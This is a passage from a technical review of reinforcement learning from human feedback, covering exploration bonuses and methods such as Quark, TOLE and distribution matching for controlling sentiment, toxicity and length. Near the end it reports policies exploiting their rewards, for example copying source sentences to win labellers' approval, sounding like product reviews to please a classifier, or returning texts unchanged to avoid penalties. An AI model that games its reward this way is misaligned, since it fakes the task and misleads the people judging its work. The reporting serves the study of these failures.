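where $\tilde y_i$ are the responses sampled from the reference model so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term makes those responses less likely. With only two possible responses, lowering the common one necessarily raises the rare one, even before anyone has seen it. Once the policy samples it, the labels show that it is better.

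The number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$, with no explicit exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. Here $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover all the responses that the allowed policies might produce. It is at most 2 in the example with two responses, but it could be extremely large for text, because lowering the probability of familiar responses mostly shifts probability to nonsense. The guarantee is useful only if the set of allowed policies has enough structure to keep $C$ small, and it assumes that the algorithm can exactly minimize a difficult loss function.

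The number of labels still grows with a different exponential factor, $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true rewards. This factor is 55 for a range of 1 and nearly 500 million for a range of 5. When one response's reward is five points higher, the other response wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so measuring the gap takes many labels.

One result seems to make the bonus unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm that also compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model, but uses its current estimates without adding a bonus. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$. In their simulations, the algorithm performed about as well as methods with explicit exploration.

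The guarantee holds because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can be from the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response's probability differs between the two by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the reference model already samples the responses the best policy favors at some minimum rate. But the same factor also multiplies the bound on the shortfall. The factor is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$, so the result is compatible with the exponential lower bound. A developer who uses a strong penalty may need no bonus, but the theorem is little help to one who wants the policy to find very different responses.

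Some exploration bonuses don't encourage exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) examine methods that train the reward model to fit the comparisons, with a bonus for raising the best achievable objective. They prove that with the usual KL penalty, the bonus doesn't change the resulting policies. The reward model can increase the bonus by adding the same constant to every score, which affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. With several other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already gives often.

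Under the paper's definition, a valid bonus must more strongly encourage responses that earlier policies rarely sampled. XPO's term meets this requirement because it most strongly discourages the responses that the reference model samples most. The team's own bonus also meets it, and the team reports better alignment with this bonus than with several earlier methods, including XPO.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on past comparisons. They represent each pair of responses by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the two responses' internal representations in a language model. The uncertainty about a pair is

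$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

where the sum covers all pairs labelled so far, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant. The method recalculates $\gamma$ each round from past comparisons, which keeps the typical size of $b$ stable. If $\lambda = 1$ and 99 earlier comparisons had the same unit vector as a new pair, then $b = 0.1\gamma$. For a pair unrelated to any earlier one, $b = \gamma$.

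The practical version of this method is better at giving known responses another chance than at finding new ones. Its bonus applies only to responses already in the training data, and it enters as

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + b\right)$$

The slope of $\sigma$ is steepest at zero. If a response is as likely as it was at the start of training, raising $b$ from 0 to 3 therefore reduces the push from 0.25 to 0.05. If training has already lowered the first term to −3, the same change raises the push from 0.05 to 0.25. The larger push can make a response likely again after a few unlucky labels lowered its probability, which is one of the problems the paper aims to solve.

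Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines, and Xie and colleagues report that XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels. Neither method trains a separate reward model. These gains are compatible with the failed attempts at Google DeepMind, since a bonus can improve online DPO without making it as label-efficient as online training with a reward model.

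## Training for one attribute, and how it compares

A developer who wants to change one attribute of a policy's text can often use an existing classifier for that attribute instead of collecting preferences. The simplest reward is the classifier's probability $P(c \mid y)$ that a text $y$ has the attribute $c$. To reduce toxicity, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used one minus the toxicity score from Perspective, a Google service that rates comments. Ziegler and colleagues used log-odds instead in a test with a classifier of Amazon reviews.

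Reward variance depends on whether the reward is a probability or its log-odds. Log-odds of −6 and −4 correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.8%. If all of a policy's responses are clearly negative, their probabilities are nearly equal, but their log-odds still differ enough to identify the one closest to positive. However, log-odds also keep rising once a text is unmistakably positive. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points, which rewards the policy for exaggerating.

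### How often the attribute appears at the start

Much of the research on attribute control uses GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. On a standard sentiment test, it continues neutral prompts positively 50% of the time and negative prompts 0% of the time. The 0% is partly a result of the test's design, which classifies prompts by the sentiment of GPT-2's own continuations. Still, the success rate before training clearly varies a lot within one task, so the variance of a reward of 1 or 0 can be anywhere from zero to its maximum, depending on the prompt.

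When the goal is to reduce toxicity, the desired behaviour is already common. Given a non-toxic prompt and 25 attempts, GPT-2-large writes at least one toxic continuation 52% of the time. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, about 3% of continuations would be toxic, and 79% of groups of eight would contain none. A graded score such as Perspective's would still differ among the eight continuations in such a group, but the differences would mostly reflect how harmless each one is.

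When an attribute is too rare in a model's output, supervised training can make it common enough to learn from. Li and colleagues needed this step before training GPT-2 to write restaurant reviews about a chosen cuisine, because the original model did not produce text on the topic.

### Finding the words that earned the reward

Even when the attribute is common, a score for the whole text does not show which words produced it. The table gives an example using a made-up sentence and an imaginary sentiment classifier.

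| Text so far | Probability of positive sentiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The plot was | 0.50 | |
| … slow | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| … but | 0.35 | +0.20 |
| … I loved | 0.90 | +0.55 |
| … it | 0.92 | +0.02 |

With one reward for the finished sentence, every word gets 0.92, including "slow". The changes in the last column separate the words that helped from the one that didn't.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this idea with sentences instead of words. They trained GPT-2-large with PPO against Perspective, once with a single reward for the whole continuation and once with a reward after each sentence. If $T$ is the toxicity score, the reward for sentence $j$ was

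$$r_j = T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

These rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, so both versions favour the same finished texts. Without discounting, the rewards from sentence $j$ onwards add up to the score of the text before sentence $j$ minus the final score. That earlier text is already fixed when the policy writes sentence $j$, so its score acts as a baseline.

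The team sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores. Over three runs, the average fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text rewards and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence rewards, and the text stayed more fluent. The policy, classifier and algorithm were the same, so this is good evidence that assigning credit to specific parts of the text helps a model learn more from each rollout. Sentence rewards required more classifier calls per rollout. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so the experiment does not show how the benefit changes with length.

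*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) gets denser rewards from a language model's critique of the text. *λ-GRPO* (2025) adds learnable token preferences to GRPO, which gives each response a single advantage.

### TOLE: a reward for every token

Li and colleagues' method, TOLE, rewards each token separately. It starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i})\,\frac{P(c \mid y_{\le i})}{P(c \mid y_{<i})}$$

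To write text with attribute $c$, a model should multiply each token's usual probability by the factor by which that token changes the probability of the attribute. TOLE's reward uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio:

$$r_i = \sigma\big(P(c \mid y_{\le i}) - P(c \mid y_{<i})\big)$$

This makes the signal weak while the attribute is still unlikely. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the probability, as does going from 40% to 80%, but the differences are 0.01 and 0.40. The function $\sigma$ also gives a reward of 0.5 to a token that leaves the attribute's probability unchanged. The published update formula subtracts no baseline, so this constant offset adds gradient variance.

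Before $\sigma$ is applied, the reward has the same form as PPO's advantage with $\lambda = 0$, except that a fixed classifier replaces the critic. The developer doesn't have to train a critic, but the classifier's mistakes bias the gradient just as a critic's would.

A classifier could make such a mistake when judging unfinished text. An ordinary classifier may label "The food was not" as negative, although the next words could be "bad at all". Li and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on partial sentences, but it made almost no difference. Policies trained with it continued negative prompts positively 69.1% of the time, compared with 69.4% for those trained with the ordinary classifier.

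### Why TOLE adds noise on purpose

TOLE does not use the token rewards directly. It sorts them, divides them into equally populated intervals, and replaces a reward $r$ in the interval from $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}$ with

$$\hat r = q_i + (q_{i+1}-q_i)\,\epsilon(r-q_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ adds random noise to its argument. On average, this shrinks differences within an interval and leaves most of the difference between intervals. If two tokens' rewards differ by 0.02 in an interval 0.05 wide, the average difference becomes 0.001.

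The noise slows early learning because it adds gradient variance. Later in training, the flattening can help. Suppose the classifier scores "wonderful" slightly above "great" because of a quirk in its training data. With the original scores, the policy always gains a little by choosing "wonderful", so over many updates it may stop using "great". The altered scores almost remove that incentive, while both words still score far above "awful".

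This fits the team's results. When the classifier's original scores were used as rewards, control accuracy and the variety of the text declined. Quantising the scores into intervals and adding noise slowed training at first but led to better control by the end. With noise alone, training was sensitive to the size of the noise. The team reports no run with intervals alone, so the experiments don't show whether the noise is necessary. The number of intervals barely affected the final result, though training converged fastest with five or seven.

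In another test, the team kept both steps but gave each token the reward for the whole sentence, and training converged much more slowly. The result agrees with the sentence-reward experiment, but the paper shows it only in a graph.

### TOLE against PPO and Quark

The next table gives the share of continuations with the requested sentiment when the prompt had the opposite sentiment. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. FUDGE steers the original model during generation, without reinforcement learning.

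| Method | Negative prompt, positive target | Positive prompt, negative target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 56.0% | 66.8% | 265.8 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 68.1% | 18.3 |
| Quark | 47.3% | 70.5% | 16.9 |
| TOLE | 69.4% | 72.8% | 17.1 |

TOLE led by a large margin in one direction and a small margin in the other. On neutral prompts, all three reinforcement learning methods reached between 94% and 98%. TOLE trained only a small set of prompt parameters, while PPO and Quark updated the whole model.

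The methods were not compared under equal conditions. PPO's result for the positive target matches the one in *Quark* to two decimal places, so it probably does not come from a new run. Human raters also saw a much smaller gap between TOLE and Quark. On an even mix of neutral and opposite prompts, five students gave TOLE 8.2 out of 10 for matching the requested sentiment and Quark 8.0.

The toxicity results depend even more on who ran the test. This table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, as scored by Perspective.

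| Method | Lu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| TOLE | | 10.5% |

TOLE has the best result in its own paper, but its rate there is three times the rate Quark originally achieved. This is probably because Lu and colleagues trained Quark directly on Perspective's scores, while Li and colleagues trained a separate toxicity classifier. If Li and colleagues used their classifier for all three methods, part of the difference between the columns comes from Quark originally being trained on the same scorer that evaluated it. Changes to Perspective over time could also contribute.

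### Quark: training on ranked samples

Quark avoids multiplying a gradient by a noisy reward. It repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes continuations, and the classifier scores them.
2. The algorithm sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups. Each group has its own *reward token*, a marker that goes in front of the prompt.
3. The policy trains on all five groups with the ordinary next-token loss, plus a KL penalty.

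The policy thus learns what high- and low-scoring text looks like. To get high-scoring text, the developer puts the top group's marker before the prompt, both when collecting new samples and after training.

Only the order of the scores matters, so probabilities and log-odds give the same groups. The method also needs no critic or baseline. However, it ranks continuations of different prompts together, so the top group can consist mostly of continuations of easy prompts, while the best continuation of a difficult prompt falls into a lower group. Group normalisation avoids this by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

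Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. They measured toxicity as the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and diversity as the share of distinct word pairs.

| Version | Toxicity | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 0.79 | 12.7 |
| Trains on the top group only | 0.115 | 0.43 | 21.9 |
| Collects samples with random reward tokens | 0.286 | not comparable | 12.4 |

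Training on the top group alone lowers toxicity further but produces repetitive, less fluent text, probably because the policy overfits to those samples. Sampling with random markers yields fewer good continuations. For a fixed number of gradient steps, collecting new samples more often also lowers toxicity, so Quark still depends on fresh samples.

Quark and PPO differed less in human judgments of toxicity than in Perspective scores. On prompts like those in training, judges rated each method's output less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons. On creative-writing prompts, they rated Quark's output less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

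### Distribution matching and its baseline

Another approach begins by describing what the finished policy's output should look like. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 to include the word "amazing" in every text. The natural target is the original model's distribution restricted to texts with that word:

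$$p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}, \qquad P(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,b(y)$$

where $b(y)$ is 1 if the text contains "amazing" and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is how often the original model uses the word, about once in 10,000 texts. Training minimises the KL divergence from $p$ to the policy. Apart from a constant factor, the update direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - Z\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

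The ratio $P/\pi_\theta$ replaces the reward. Its expected value under the policy is always $Z$, so $Z$ is a natural baseline. $Z$ also stays the same throughout training, so the algorithm can estimate it from all the samples so far.

This baseline matters most late in training. At the start, the ratio is 1 for the rare texts with the word and 0 for all others, so subtracting 0.0001 changes little. When the policy matches the target, the true gradient is zero and the ratio equals $Z$ for every text. Subtracting the baseline then makes the update from each sample exactly zero, whereas without it each sample would still push up its own probability.

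The team measured lower gradient variance with the baseline on two tasks, with three runs each. On the "amazing" task with batches of 256, the version with the baseline needed a million samples before half its texts contained the word. Without the baseline, the policy never reached that level. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, it took four million samples but about half as many updates as with batches of 256.

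The reward checks for one word, so it is never wrong, but this task still took a million samples. At the start, a batch of 256 samples has only a 2.5% chance of containing the word.

Across six tasks, plain REINFORCE met the requirements quickly but moved far from the original model and produced less varied text. A version with a KL penalty stayed closer to it, but training was very unstable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes RLHF with such a penalty as a special case of distribution matching. Distribution matching can also set proportions, such as mentioning women in half of all biographies, which a separate score for each text cannot express.

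### Control without reinforcement learning

Sometimes a developer can leave the policy unchanged and adjust its word choices during generation. FUDGE multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Suppose the next word is "terrible" with probability 60%, "fine" with 30% and "lovely" with 10%, and the classifier estimates the chances of a positive text after each at 5%, 50% and 95%. Multiplying and rescaling changes the word probabilities to 11%, 55% and 35%.

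FUDGE needs no training rollouts, but its classifier has to rate candidates at every step. According to *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), FUDGE also can't use an off-the-shelf classifier, because its classifier must predict a property of text that the model hasn't written yet. TOLE worked with an ordinary classifier, perhaps because the classifier's errors only influence training and don't directly affect the choice of each word.

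Steering often harmed fluency in the GPT-2 experiments. The most extreme case was FUDGE, which had a perplexity of 266 in the sentiment test. In Wu and colleagues' toxicity test, the steering method DExperts had a toxicity score of 0.136, close to the 0.130 for PPO with whole-text rewards, but its perplexity was about twice as high.

Newer methods also have the advantage of leaving the main model unchanged. *C3TG* (2025) chooses from classifiers for 17 attributes, adjusts token probabilities, and then revises the text when the requirements conflict. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) uses one small model to guide several larger ones, though moderate toxicity remains.

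Developers can also change the policy with supervised training. *UniDetox* (2025) creates detoxifying text with GPT-2 XL and trains other models on it. This method gave the best detoxification results among those tested on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, without separate tuning for each model. A developer would therefore need a reason to use rollouts instead, such as a requirement that existing text doesn't illustrate well.

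### Attributes that a rule can check

Length is the simplest attribute to score. A word counter needs no labels and always returns the right number, so the reward has no noise if the goal is a certain number of words. Responses also tend to vary in length from the start of training.

A policy trained on correct length labels can still learn to rely on other cues. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) used supervised training to teach a model to write short or long news headlines on request. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when it matched the length of the article's original headline, but only 64.1% when it didn't. The model had partly learned to guess the length from the article, because some topics usually have longer headlines.

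To fix this, they generated a second headline of the other length for each article and discarded those that failed the length check. They added the rest to the original training data and retrained the model, which raised accuracy on a balanced test from 78.0% to 82.5%. Reinforcement learning with a length reward should also discourage the shortcut, provided that training includes requests that clash with the article, but they did not test this.

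Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when a rule can go directly into the training loss. Lu and colleagues used Quark to reduce repetition, with the share of unique phrases as the reward. Quark raised a diversity score from 0.04 to 0.35. An existing loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens reached 0.61, and combining the two reached 0.67.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based rewards on a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it to change a text's reading difficulty or formality by a specified amount. Formulas based on features such as sentence length and parts of speech scored each rewrite on both attributes. They trained the model using a policy-gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline, and the reward penalised the distance between the requested and actual scores.

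The next table splits the error into two parts. "Wrong amount" is the requested attribute's distance from its target divided by the size of the requested change, so an unchanged text scores 1. "Side effects" is the share of the total change that affects the other attribute.

| Method | Total error | Wrong amount | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 responses | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
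| Reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Same, rewarding only the right amount | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Same, penalising only side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The trained policy did much better with one response than the original model did with the best of 128. The best-of-128 result also shows that the original model could already write better responses, though it rarely did before reinforcement learning made them common.

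Training did not reduce side effects. The original model scores better on this measure partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects without doing the task. Penalising only side effects nearly eliminated them but made the requested change less accurate than leaving the text alone. Rewarding only the right amount controlled that amount less well than the combined reward did. The team suggests that the narrower reward gave too many responses the same score, which encouraged overfitting.

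These errors remain even though the formulas are perfectly consistent. The score also doesn't measure whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning. For this reason, Yu and colleagues included a similarity term in their reward when they trained models of about the same size to detoxify sentences.

### How the two kinds of task compare

No experiment above compares training the same policy on a single attribute with training it on overall quality while holding everything else equal. The evidence for some differences between the two is stronger than for others.

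| Point of comparison | One attribute | Overall quality | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label cost | Often none if a classifier exists | New comparisons are usually necessary | Partly measured, under unequal conditions |
| Reward variance at the start | From none to the maximum, depending on the prompt | Depends on the policy and reward model | Inferred |
| Type of error | Unfamiliar text, or too narrow a definition | These, plus disagreement about what matters | Mostly inferred |
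| Locating credit | Often possible by sentence or word | Harder when quality depends on the whole response | Inferred across tasks, measured for toxicity |
| Shortcuts | Neglects whatever the classifier ignores | Exploits habits of the judges | Observed in separate tasks |

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries, but this twelvefold ratio does not measure how many labels each task needs. For style, results were similar with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons and worse with fewer. For summaries, there was no clear trend as the number of comparisons grew. The policy trained with 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained with 30,000 on 40% of Reddit posts and 62% of news articles. It beat the one trained with 15,000 on 79% of Reddit posts and 47% of news articles.

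Summaries were also up to three times as long as the style continuations, and collecting labels on the current policy's output helped only with summaries. Both tasks used a fixed two million rollouts, so the experiment didn't measure which task needs fewer.

Training for even a single attribute can take more than 5,000 labels. In a test with simulated judges and a smaller GPT-2, the same team needed 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons to raise a known sentiment score nearly as much as training directly on that score did. Satisfying human judges took fewer comparisons, perhaps because they only had to prefer the result to the original model's text.

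An existing language model may also replace a purpose-built classifier. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models consistently detected toxicity better than their base models. General preference alignment can also use AI judges, so attribute control is no longer the only approach with cheap labels.

Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by collecting two kinds of feedback on answers to the same questions. The same group of workers either marked specific errors in one answer or compared the overall quality of four. Each task took about six minutes per question. Workers agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better.

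The team trained separate reward models for irrelevant content, factual errors and missing information. The policy trained with all three did better on every type of error than one trained on overall preferences. This supports using specific feedback over overall preferences when the labelling effort is similar, but the policy trained on specific feedback also received rewards within each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of specific labels. The evaluation also measured the same errors the specific rewards targeted.

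Judging a single attribute does not always produce cleaner labels. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time about sentiment and 46% about Reddit summaries. Unlike a word count, a request for "positive and happy" text leaves room for interpretation.

As a developer adds attributes, the task starts to resemble general alignment, because someone has to decide how to combine the scores. TOLE trains a small network to set each classifier's weight for each token, so that "sushi" can count mainly towards the cuisine and "delicious" towards the sentiment. In a test that controlled sentiment, cuisine and tense together, replacing this network with a plain average cut accuracy on tense from 89.5% to 70.8%.

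Shortcuts are a risk in both kinds of task. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on the Amazon review classifier with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the second policy's story continuations 77% of the time. The classifier had learned from product reviews, so a continuation could score well by sounding like a favourable review without being a happy continuation of the story. The human-trained policy also had an advantage because the same labelling service provided its training labels and the final judgements.

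The summarisation policies, trained on human judgements of overall quality, also learned a shortcut. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate and was easy for labellers to check. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which the researchers took as a sign that the labels did not capture the quality they wanted.
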